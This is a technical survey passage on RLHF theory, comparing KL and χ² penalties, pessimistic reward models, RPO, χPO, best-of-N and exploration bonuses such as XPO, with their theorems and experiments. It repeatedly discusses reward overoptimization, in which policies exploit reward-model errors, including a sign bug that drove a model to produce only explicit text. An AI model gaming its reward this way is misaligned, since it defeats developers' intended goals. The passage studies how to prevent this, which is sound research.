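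Without the KL penalty, a policy trained for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "easily easily easily". The penalty kept text fluent, but it did not correct the reward when a coding error reversed its sign. The error left the policy close to natural language, and because the labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else.

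The researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at 6 or 10 nats, because runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. None of these settings came from an estimate of the reward model's error, which Jin and colleagues' Γ has to exceed.

The penalty also has a Bayesian reading that does not depend on caution. The optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) takes this view. On this view, the penalty helps define the distribution the developer wants, and it would belong in the objective even if the reward were known exactly.

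### A pessimistic estimator for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what pessimism would require when the data are comparisons. They assume that the reward is linear, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ turns a prompt and response into a list of d known features and θ is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, φ would be the pretrained network without its last layer, held fixed. Their method has three steps:

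1. Fit the weights to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives an estimate θ̂.
2. Collect all the weights that remain plausible. These are the θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) is at most f², where Σ is built from the feature differences within each compared pair and f shrinks roughly like √(d/n) for n comparisons.
3. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any plausible θ gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

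Because the reward is linear, the score has an explicit formula. If φ_π is the average feature list of the policy's responses, then

score(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · √( (φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v) ).

The second term is a genuine confidence width. The formula includes the fixed list v because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. If all responses share a feature, no comparison tests its weight, so with v = 0 the formula would assign enormous uncertainty to a weight that can't affect the choice. Setting v to the features of a common response removes the problem. Building Σ from differences also avoids the flaw in Zhang and colleagues' embedding formula.

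Zhu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times the width at the best policy. Like the bound of Jin and colleagues, this one doesn't depend on how well the data cover the other policies. They also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case loss by more than a constant factor. Finally, they construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss falls like 1/√n.

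The formula depends on fixed features, but in practice developers train the whole network, so the features change. The set of plausible reward functions then has no simple shape, and the developer would have to search it again for each candidate policy. AdvPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, approximates this search by varying only the last layer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks. They suggest that the penalty in InstructGPT's training, which keeps the policy near the original model, can introduce pessimism instead, and say their analysis supplies "a theoretical rationale" for it.

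This endorsement is weaker than it sounds, because neither theorem contains a KL term. The policy that fails in their four-response problem has no penalty, and the policy that succeeds has one computed from Σ. The theorems therefore leave open whether the KL penalty behaves more like the Σ penalty or like no penalty.

### Why a logarithm may be too weak

Huang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on overoptimization, argue that it behaves too much like the first. Their starting point is how an error in the reward model carries over from the reference policy's responses to those of a new policy π:

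E_π[ |error| ] = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) · |error| ] ≤ √C(π) · √( E_ref[ error² ] ).

The equality reweights responses from the reference policy to match how often π would produce them, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Fitting the reward model makes the last factor small. The other factor is the square root of the coverage coefficient C, so penalizing C, or equivalently the χ² divergence, limits the error as Γ is supposed to. Their version of the bound is stated for differences between rewards. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, whereas C averages the ratio itself.

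The table shows the effect of raising one response's probability to 50% while scaling down all the others by the same factor. The last column applies the inequality to a reward model whose root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.01.

| Reference probability | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient C | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.017 |
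| 0.001 | 2.8 | 250 | 0.16 |
| 0.000001 | 6.2 | 250,000 | 5 |

In the middle row, the raised response contributes 3.1 nats to the KL divergence, and the others, which have become less likely, subtract 0.3. The χ² divergence is about 125, half the coverage coefficient C. Between the middle row and the last, the KL divergence slightly more than doubles while C grows a thousandfold. Rescaling β can't fix this, because a β large enough to prevent the change in the last row would also prevent many harmless ones.

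Huang and colleagues give an example of the damage. The dataset has n comparisons, and the reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and which is which can be learned only from the data. For n = 100, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. Suppose this happens and the fitted reward model favours the wrong rare response.

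| β | KL: probability of the wrong response | KL: true reward | χ²: probability of the wrong response | χ²: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.002 | 6% | 0.47 |

The reference policy scores about 0.26, so training with the KL penalty at β = 0.1 leaves the policy worse than it started. The χ² penalty uses the same wrong reward model and loses little at any of the three settings. But the KL penalty does fairly well at β = 0.2, so Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to prove that for some problems no β is satisfactory. Coste and colleagues found a milder form of this dilemma with their single reward models.

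The general reason is that the KL and χ² penalties differ in how far they let an estimated reward move the policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β can make a response up to exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With a χ² penalty, the limit is about 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05, these limits are roughly 500 million and 21. χPO, a modified form of DPO, builds the χ² limit into training.

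### Greedy estimates under a KL penalty

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their learner fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses the policy that exactly maximizes the KL-penalized objective for that model. They call this greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertainty and subtracts no penalty for it.

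With a fixed dataset, a learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the optimum. The pessimistic algorithm of Xiong and colleagues had a guarantee of order 1/ε², so for ε = 0.01 the factor falls from 10,000 to 100. If the learner gathers new comparisons, its regret (the total shortfall over T rounds) grows only like log T, whereas the classical lower bound without a KL penalty is √T. Zhao and colleagues had obtained both rates earlier in 2025, but their algorithms used pessimism and optimism. Wu and colleagues prove that the rates hold without either and extend them to preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

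With a fixed dataset and Bradley–Terry preferences, the proof runs as follows:

1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does the normalizing number Z. Any policy that is optimal for some reward function therefore stays within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy on every response, upwards or downwards.
2. The loss from using an estimate in place of the true reward is at most 1/β times the average squared error, where the average runs over responses from another policy of this same kind.
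3. By step 1, exchanging that policy for the reference policy multiplies the average by a bounded factor.
4. Fitting the comparisons makes the squared error on the reference policy's responses shrink like 1/n, provided the data cover those responses, and the loss shrinks with it.

The faster rate comes from the square in step 2. With a KL penalty, the policy changes gradually with the estimated rewards instead of switching abruptly, so small errors near the optimum cause little loss. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the first is better by 0.1 but the reward model scores it 0.1 lower. A learner with no penalty always gives the worse response and loses 0.1. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives the better response 52.5% of the time and the learned policy gives it 47.5% of the time, a loss of 0.005. If the true and estimated gaps are both ten times smaller,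 the loss falls tenfold without the penalty and a hundredfold with it.

Step 1 also explains why the online learner needs no optimism. The learner keeps sampling every response that the reference policy gives, so it keeps collecting evidence about all of them. Taken at face value, this argument would make exploration bonuses unnecessary.

### Two measures of success

The two results are compatible because they use different measures. Wu and colleagues measure the shortfall in the penalized objective, E[r] − β · KL, against the policy that maximizes it. Huang and colleagues measure the shortfall in true reward against any policy that the data cover. Suppose a response has reference probability 0.001 and a true reward 0.25 higher than all the others. At β = 0.05, the exact optimum of the penalized objective has zero shortfall by the first measure, but it gives that response only 13% of the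 time and so forgoes about 0.22 in true reward.

A smaller β would bring the two measures together, but it also increases the bound. The number of comparisons in the guarantee contains the factor from step 3, which for regret is exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, a value that Huang and colleagues describe as standard for DPO, this is about 5 × 10⁸. For a fixed dataset with Bradley–Terry preferences, the factor is exp(2/β), or about 2 × 10¹⁷ at the same β. This constant includes the coverage of the target policy, which is why the theorem seems to need data that cover only the reference policy. A smaller β also reduces the benefit of the square. In the two-response example, the same mistake at β = 0.05 causes a loss of 0.076, most of what the learner with no penalty loses.

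Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The example with the safe response suggests that part of it is. The KL penalty fails there whenever the number of comparisons n is at most exp(1/(2β)), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.05. With that many comparisons, a learner given an unlucky dataset chooses the wrong rare response half the time and falls 0.5 short even in the penalized objective. Always giving the safe response would fall only 0.035 short. So caution can help even in the penalized objective, which is Wu and colleagues' own measure, when the penalty is weak and the data are limited.

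Their simulations don't reach this regime. They used six possible responses, five-dimensional features and β = 1, so exp(1/β) was only 2.7. The greedy learner did about as well as the optimistic ones, with slightly higher regret. This result supports the theorem when its constant is small, but it is weak evidence about how a language model trained with a β of 0.05 would behave.

### Training without the penalty

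If the KL term is a stand-in for pessimism, a pessimistic reward model should make it unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a method called PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning). PET starts with an ordinary reward model, which scores 64 responses from the reference model for each prompt. An update then lowers the score of the highest-scoring response relative to that of a reference response. A second term in the loss keeps the reward model's predictions in line with the human comparisons, so a response keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. This resembles the third step of Zhu and colleagues, but uses gradient descent instead of the explicit formula.

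Xu and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with and without a KL penalty. They used a larger language model to judge how often the policy's summaries were better than human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
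| PET | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The model before preference training won 25.6%. Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse but the PET model didn't, which is good evidence that the fine-tuning removed errors PPO would otherwise have exploited. PET does little to improve summaries, since its 40.8% is hardly distinguishable from the standard recipe's 40.2%. Xu and colleagues found a clearer advantage in writing positive film reviews, where PET scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for DPO.

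The policy at 114 nats is hard for either side of the earlier argument to explain. Because KL averages logarithms, C is always at least exp(KL), so this policy has a coverage coefficient above 10⁴⁹. A χ² penalty would have ruled it out even more firmly than a KL penalty, yet its summaries were as good as those of a policy that stayed within 10 nats. Distance between whole responses evidently overstates the danger when the reward model generalizes well from similar responses. The theorem for PET uses a less strict measure of coverage, based on the reward model's errors, but it applies only to best-of-N policies and so doesn't explain the PPO result.

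Like pessimism, the KL penalty favors responses that the data are likely to contain. It also limits how far a mistaken reward can move the policy, though at small β the limit is extremely loose. But the penalty doesn't depend on the amount of evidence. If a developer collects a hundred times as many comparisons, a confidence width shrinks to about a tenth, while the KL penalty stays the same until someone changes β. Developers choose β by trial, and the penalty reflects the reward model's accuracy only to the extent that this choice does. Even a developer with a perfect reward model for style might keep the penalty because it keeps the text coherent, which is the reason Ziegler and colleagues gave in 2019.

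## Pessimistic versions of DPO

DPO's derivation includes the KL penalty, so DPO shares the penalty's weakness as a form of pessimism, because β stays the same whether there are many comparisons or few. Theorists have tried to fix this with losses that are almost as easy to optimize as DPO's. One approach adds a supervised term to the loss, and another changes the formula that converts probabilities into rewards.

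### A term practitioners already used

DPO's loss depends only on the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The loss can therefore improve while both probabilities fall, as often happens in practice. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives a and b 45% of the time each and c 10% of the time, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which a was preferred to b. Any policy that sometimes gives a and never gives b minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives a and c half the time each. That policy's average reward is 0.5, lower than the reference policy's 0.675.

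Practitioners had already run into this problem and tried fixes that didn't require a theory of uncertainty. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) mentions two. Pal and colleagues added a term that discourages DPO from lowering the probability of preferred responses, and Pang and colleagues added the ordinary supervised loss on those responses to improve reasoning. In the three-response example, adding −log π(a) to the loss makes always giving *a* the only optimum.

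### From an adversary to a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues derive the same term from pessimism. To avoid Zhu and colleagues' search through every plausible reward function, which is impractical for a large network, they replace the hard limit on plausibility with a price. Let L(r) be the usual Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function r on the comparisons. The derivation then has four steps:

1. For each policy π, an adversary picks the reward function that minimizes L(r) + α · { E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }. The developer picks the policy for which this minimum is highest.
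2. Swap the order, so that the adversary picks r first and the policy then maximizes against it.
3. For a fixed r, the best policy is the reweighted reference policy from the derivation of DPO, and its penalized reward is β log Z(x). This leaves L(r) + α · E_base[ β log Z(x) − r(x,y) ].
4. Express r through its optimal policy, as DPO does. The Z(x) terms cancel, and the objective becomes the DPO loss minus αβ · E_base[ log π(y|x) ].

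The adversary can lower the reward of an uncompared response without fitting the data any worse, but lowering the reward of a response that people often preferred increases L(r). α sets how much bad fit the adversary will accept. The baseline policy appears because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Liu and colleagues use the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, which turns the last term into supervised fine-tuning on those responses. They call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

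For the problem in step 1, they prove that the learned policy's shortfall in true reward shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the target policy and the baseline, even if they cover no other policy. Step 2 extends the result to the loss developers can actually train with, under a condition discussed below.

Cen and colleagues derive the same loss by starting from the reward model. Their method picks the reward function that minimizes L(r) + α · J(r), where J(r) is the penalized reward of the best policy for r. Among reward functions that fit about equally well, it therefore picks the one with the lowest J(r). Flipping the sign of the α term gives an optimistic method for online training. Their error bound also shrinks like 1/√n, but only for rewards that are linear in known features. Its constants depend on how well the data cover the policy that the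 method produces, which makes the guarantee weaker than the single-policy guarantee that pessimism usually provides.

### What the supervised term achieved

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, each with and without the extra term. They kept β, the learning rate and the batch size the same. GPT-4 judged the head-to-head comparisons and both benchmarks.

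| | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 21.15% | 23.28% | 15.36% | 15.51% |

RPO does better in every comparison, but by small margins. The head-to-head comparisons used 150 prompts per model, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so either result alone could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also found that the probability of preferred responses fell much less with the extra term, which they interpret as evidence of less overoptimization. But the term directly rewards that probability, so the probability would fall less even if the model's own responses were no better.

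Cen and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on overoptimization. They trained three models on multiple-choice science questions, pairing each question's correct answer with each of its wrong answers, and measured accuracy during training. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 steps, while their method's held steady. But the preferred answer in this test is always the correct one, so a supervised term on preferred answers could help simply by teaching the model those answers. The baselines were DPO and another preference method, IPO, but a comparison with supervised training alone would have been more informative.

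### The swap in step 2

Swapping the order of the two choices is harmless only if the set of reward functions is convex, a condition Liu and colleagues state. A set is convex if any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of that size computes. In DPO the language model stands in for the reward function, so the condition restricts the language models too.

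Huang and colleagues show what can go wrong by extending their earlier example with a safe response and two rare ones, each with reference probability 1/(2n). There are only two candidate reward functions, r₁, which is the true one, and r₂. Both give the safe response 0.5, but r₁ gives 1 to the first rare response and r₂ gives 1 to the second. Each gives 0 to all other responses.

Suppose neither rare response appears in the data, which happens with a probability of at least 6% for every n. Both candidates then fit the comparisons equally well. The supervised term can't separate them either, because their optimal policies differ only in that the probabilities of the two rare responses are swapped, so both policies give any response in the data the same probability. The method may therefore return the optimal policy for r₂, whatever the weight of the supervised term. With n = 100 and β = 0.05,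 that policy gives the wrong rare response more than 99% of the time, the same rate as without the supervised term.

The original problem in step 1 doesn't have this defect. A policy that must commit first faces whichever candidate is worse for it, so it gains nothing by betting on one rare response. Its best choice is the optimal policy for the average of r₁ and r₂, which gives each rare response 0.5. At the same settings this policy gives the safe response 98% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.50 instead of 0.002. If the average were among the candidates, the supervised term would select it, because its policy makes the responses in the data far more likely. With only r₁ and r₂ available, the adversary has to pick one of them, and the policy then bets everything on that pick. (The optimistic method escapes the difficulty, since both of its choices are maximizations and their order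 doesn't matter.)

A larger β would prevent the bad bet, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a large β lowers the reward. On that prompt, the safe response has a small reward, about 0.075 for n = 100, and the others have none. A policy with β large enough to be cautious on the first prompt gives the safe response at most two-thirds of the time on the second. For β up to 1/(2 log n), the average shortfall over the two prompts is at least 1/16. For larger β, it is at least about 0.04/log n. This bound falls only by a factor of three as n grows from a hundred comparisons to a million.

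This counterexample, which has two reward functions and an unlucky tie, proves that the guarantee fails, but it isn't evidence that RPO fails often. A large network can represent many functions, possibly including one close to the cautious average. If so, the supervised term would work roughly as derived. Nobody has shown that language models can represent such a function.

### χPO

Huang and colleagues' own method, χPO, avoids the adversary altogether. It keeps DPO's derivation and changes the penalty. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

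1. Many penalties have the form E_ref[ f(z) ] for some convex function f. Under mild conditions the optimal policy satisfies r = β f′(z) plus a number that depends only on the prompt. For KL, f(z) = z log z, and f′(z) is log z plus a constant, which gives DPO.
2. For the χ² divergence, f(z) = ½(z − 1)². This penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula breaks down. Adding some KL keeps every probability positive.
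3. The derivative of the sum is z + log z. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the number that depends on the prompt cancels.

The new loss is the average of −log σ( β[ φ(z_w) − φ(z_l) ] ) with φ(z) = z + log z, where z_w and z_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. DPO uses φ(z) = log z. Implementing the new loss changes one line of code and adds a clip that limits the difference inside the brackets.

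If the implied rewards of a pair differ by 0.25, with β = 0.05 and the rejected response left at its reference probability, DPO must make the preferred response 148 times as likely as it is under the reference model, while χPO needs only a factor of 4.5. When a response's probability is well below its reference probability, the logarithm dominates χPO's implied reward, so χPO can still suppress rejected responses much as DPO does.

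Fitting comparisons with a different φ amounts to pessimism because, as Huang and colleagues prove, the trained policy is the exact optimum of the objective with both penalties, for the reward function that the policy itself implies. That function can overestimate the policy's reward by at most about √C · ε, where C is the policy's coverage coefficient and ε is the typical reward error on the reference policy's responses. The χ² penalty subtracts about βC. The difference, √C · ε − βC, is at most ε²/(4β) for any C, so a policy can't keep gaining from reward errors by moving farther from the reference policy. A KL penalty subtracts at most β log C, which √C · ε exceeds when C is large enough.

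The resulting guarantee is the one theorists want. To come within ε of any target policy, χPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C(target)/ε². No convexity is necessary, but other assumptions remain:

- people choose as Bradley and Terry supposed;
- both responses in each pair come from the reference policy;
- some setting of the network's weights gives the exact optimum of the penalized objective;
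- the rewards implied by the policies under consideration stay within a bounded range.

The developer must also tune β to the target's coverage, which is unknown, and not knowing it increases the requirement by another factor of C(target). Huang and colleagues also prove that if preferences don't come from a reward, for instance because they are circular, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the target's coverage.

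### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter model and about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. The table gives win rates averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
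| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the standard configuration for DPO, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO's performance drops less than DPO's when the developer sets β too low or trains too long, although four passes at β = 0.05 hurt it as well. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy at the same β, so part of its gain may come from the strength of its penalty rather than the form. The theory predicts that no β would let DPO match χPO in general, but testing only two values of β can't confirm that.

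The runs also departed from the theory. The ratio z is a product over tokens, so if each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, z exceeds 17,000. Huang and colleagues found that such ratios could make training unstable. In five of the six settings they replaced z with its fourth root. This corresponds to a penalty between KL and χ², and it has a guarantee with a slower rate. Only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used χ² itself. In each setting they searched over four versions of φ, an extra round of tuning that DPO didn't get. The experiment provides good evidence that a penalty stronger than KL makes DPO more robust, but little evidence about χ² in particular.

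### The same penalty in best-of-N

A developer can also apply the χ² penalty without training the policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how best to use a given reward model to choose among sampled responses. It first proves that, for any method, there are problems in which the method falls short of a target policy by at least ¼ · √C · ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, that shortfall is 0.025. Best-of-N can achieve the best possible result when N is well chosen and the reference policy covers the target in a strict, worst-case sense. But past some value of N its guarantee fails, because a large sample is likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates.

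In the example with two rare responses, suppose n = 100 and the reward model favours the wrong response, which the reference policy gives 0.5% of the time. Best-of-N then returns that response about 5% of the time with N = 10, 39% with N = 100 and 99% with N = 1,000.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects sampled responses at random so that the accepted ones follow a chosen distribution. The method's chosen distribution is approximately the optimum under a χ² penalty, where a response's weight rises only linearly with its estimated reward. In the example with β = 0.05, this optimum gives the wrong response 6% of the time, and drawing more samples only brings the method closer to that figure. Huang and colleagues prove that the method attains the best possible guarantee and doesn't deteriorate as N grows. On grade-school mathematics problems,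 the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and levelled off.

This proof applies more readily to real language models than the one for χPO. The method samples directly from the penalized optimum, so the proof does not require that a network can represent that policy or that training would find it. The developer still has to choose β without knowing ε and generate many samples for every prompt.

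### Tests by other researchers

For a developer, the supervised term is the easier of the two changes to DPO. It needs only log-probabilities, which add up over tokens and stay manageable for long responses. It also trains the model on good answers, which plausibly helps for reasons unrelated to pessimism. χPO is harder to keep stable, but its proof allows for neural networks, whereas RPO's proof fails for them at the step that swaps the maximum and minimum.

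Few outside experiments have tested either method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares RPO with other methods and finds that the supervised term improves on plain DPO. It also argues that DPO declines mostly because it overfits the training pairs, which is a different problem from exploiting a reward model. The summarization results partly fit this view, because DPO got worse with each further pass through the same data, but overfitting to repeated pairs doesn't explain why a single pass at β = 0.005 ruined it.

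*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) provides the most direct comparison and introduces a rival method called PEPO. DPO's win rate again rose for a few passes over the data and then dropped sharply. PEPO outperformed both χPO and DPO with a supervised term (RPO) on every model tested, though its inventors ran the comparison. They attribute the result to the data, arguing that both older methods lose their guarantees when the developer doesn't know which policy generated the responses. This is clearly true of χPO, whose proof requires the responses to come from the reference policy. It is less clear for RPO, since Liu and colleagues' theorem allows other sources that cover the target. PEPO's lead shrank when the reference policy did generate the responses, as the explanation predicts. Many public preference datasets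 contain responses from other models, so developers who use them don't meet this condition of χPO's proof.

Most other successors have either developed the theory or taken a new approach. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to private and corrupted preference labels. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes another replacement for DPO's logarithm to address the falling probability of preferred responses, and compares it with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

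## Exploration bonuses for online DPO

A developer who can collect new comparisons during training can replace pessimism with optimism, but classical optimism needs an upper confidence bound on the reward of every response. Cen, Mei and colleagues point out that such bounds are extremely hard to construct for arbitrary neural networks, let alone language models. Even with valid bounds, the learner would have to find the response with the highest bound among too many candidates to list. Ensembles can approximate the bound, but they take several times as much compute.

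In May 2024, three groups independently published similar solutions to the problem. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, and Cen and colleagues introduced VPO, whose pessimistic version adds a supervised term to the DPO loss. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, each method is biased toward one under which the best policy would get a high reward. None of them computes a confidence bound. Kumar and Becker used this kind of bias in control theory in 1982. In DPO it becomes a single extra term that lowers the probability of certain responses, whereas the supervised term of RPO raises it.

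### XPO step by step

XPO starts from the reference policy and an empty dataset, then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, and sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask an annotator which is better, and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Find the policy that minimizes the DPO loss on all pairs so far plus α · Σ log π(ỹ|x), where the sum runs over the responses ỹ that came from the reference policy.
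4. Make this the current policy for the next round.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever round's policy performed best on validation data. With α = 0, the method is almost the same as online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy.

The extra term looks like a crude push away from familiar responses. To see why it counts as optimism, rearrange the first line of DPO's derivation:

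β log Z(x) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

The left side is the penalized reward that the best policy for r would achieve. The equation holds for every response, so it also holds on average over responses from the reference policy. The true average reward of those responses doesn't depend on which policy training produces. A policy that gives them less probability therefore implies a higher β log Z, meaning that a higher penalized reward is achievable.

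Suppose the reference policy gives response A 99% of the time and response B 1%, with β = 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities as the reference implies that A and B are equally good. A policy that gives A 40% of the time and B 60% implies that B is better by 0.5, and that the best policy would earn 0.086 more than the reference policy. If no comparison contradicts this yet, the extra term favours the second policy, so B is sampled more often. Either B turns out to be good, or annotators reject it and the DPO loss corrects the policy.

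### What the bonus guarantees

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO without a bonus can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β. Their example has a good response with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward 0.5, and the reference policy gives the good one with probability exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between only two policies, the reference policy and the optimal one. Online DPO nearly always draws the ordinary response twice, and comparing it with itself gives both policies the same DPO loss. The proof lets the learner keep the reference policy whenever there is a tie. With a fixed probability, this continues for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, and every policy in those rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. XPO's bonus breaks the tie in favour of the optimal policy after the first round.

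This bound depends strongly on β. It is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but six at β = 0.05. The XPO experiments used β = 0.1, outside the range the proposition covers, though a wider spread of rewards would have the same effect as a smaller β. The result agrees with the guarantee for greedy sampling, which needs no bonus but contains a factor of exp(1/β).

XPO's own guarantee has no such explicit factor. XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to C_cov/ε² to come within ε of the optimum of the penalized objective, where C_cov is the coverability of the set of policies that the network can represent. Coverability measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover all these policies at once, whereas coverage depends on the reference policy's responses. For a single prompt, coverability equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in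 the set gives to that response. In the example with two responses, it is at most 2, however rare the good response is.

Nobody knows the value of C_cov for a real model, and the theorem's setting for α depends on it. If the set contained a policy for every possible ten-token response, C_cov would be about 10^47, so the theorem is useful only if the policies overlap heavily. The theorem also assumes that the set contains the optimal policy, that the log-ratios to the reference policy are bounded, and that step 3 finds the exact minimum. The loss in step 3 isn't convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimize as β shrinks.

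The guarantees for the other two methods are weaker in this respect. VPO's guarantee covers only rewards linear in known features, and its regret bound contains exp(C/β), where C limits the size of the reward parameters. SELM's bound, for a variant closer to XPO, contains an exponential of the largest log-ratio between a policy and the reference policy. If true rewards span 0 to 1, the optimal policy has a log-ratio with absolute value at least 1/(2β), so the number of comparisons the bound requires again grows at least like exp(1/β).

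### Two other ways to anchor the reward

Zhang, Yu et al. and Cen et al. both start from the reward function and add α · β log Z to the objective for fitting it. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, and adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises β log Z by the same amount. Unless this constant is fixed, the bonus can grow without limit without any exploration.

In SELM, the bonus uses the reward of the policy's response minus the reward of a response from the reference policy, so any constant cancels. In VPO, the fit considers only reward functions whose average is zero under a fixed "calibration policy", π_cal. The bonus then becomes

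−β · E_cal[ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ],

which rewards moving probability away from the calibration policy's responses. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, this is XPO's term again, up to a constant. The choice of anchor therefore decides which responses the bonus pushes down.

### Experiments with the three methods

Zhang, Yu and colleagues split about 61,000 prompts across three rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote one new response per prompt, and a small ranking model compared it with the two responses already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three formed a training pair. The baseline, iterative DPO, went through the same rounds without the bonus. The researchers tuned the baseline by grid search and used the same settings for SELM, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

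Cen and colleagues reused this set-up and the published baseline scores. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds on a different version of Llama 3. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the third round.

| Method | Starting model | Iterative DPO | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 22.19% | 24.25% |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.17% | 34.67% |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 22.19% | 22.15% |
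| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 27.33% | 29.35% |

The gains in win rate are at most about two points, and Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these win rates by 3 to 4 points. On Zephyr, SELM was level with or slightly behind DPO after the first two rounds. On Llama, its final score beat DPO's best round by less than a point. VPO led DPO by two points after one round, 22.53% to 20.53%, and then lost the lead. VPO's scores come from the better of two ways of ranking responses.

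Other measurements favour the bonus somewhat more. XPO scored 27.2 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, against 24.9 for DPO. It also raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 73.5% to 76.0%, while DPO lowered it slightly. A third model learned from the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, and so used four times as many samples. It did better than XPO on AlpacaEval and mathematics but worse on Arena-Hard. On summaries of Reddit posts, Cen and colleagues found that VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's early in training but ended higher. In small simulated bandits, VPO also did slightly worse in the first hundred rounds and better later, as a learner that explores should.

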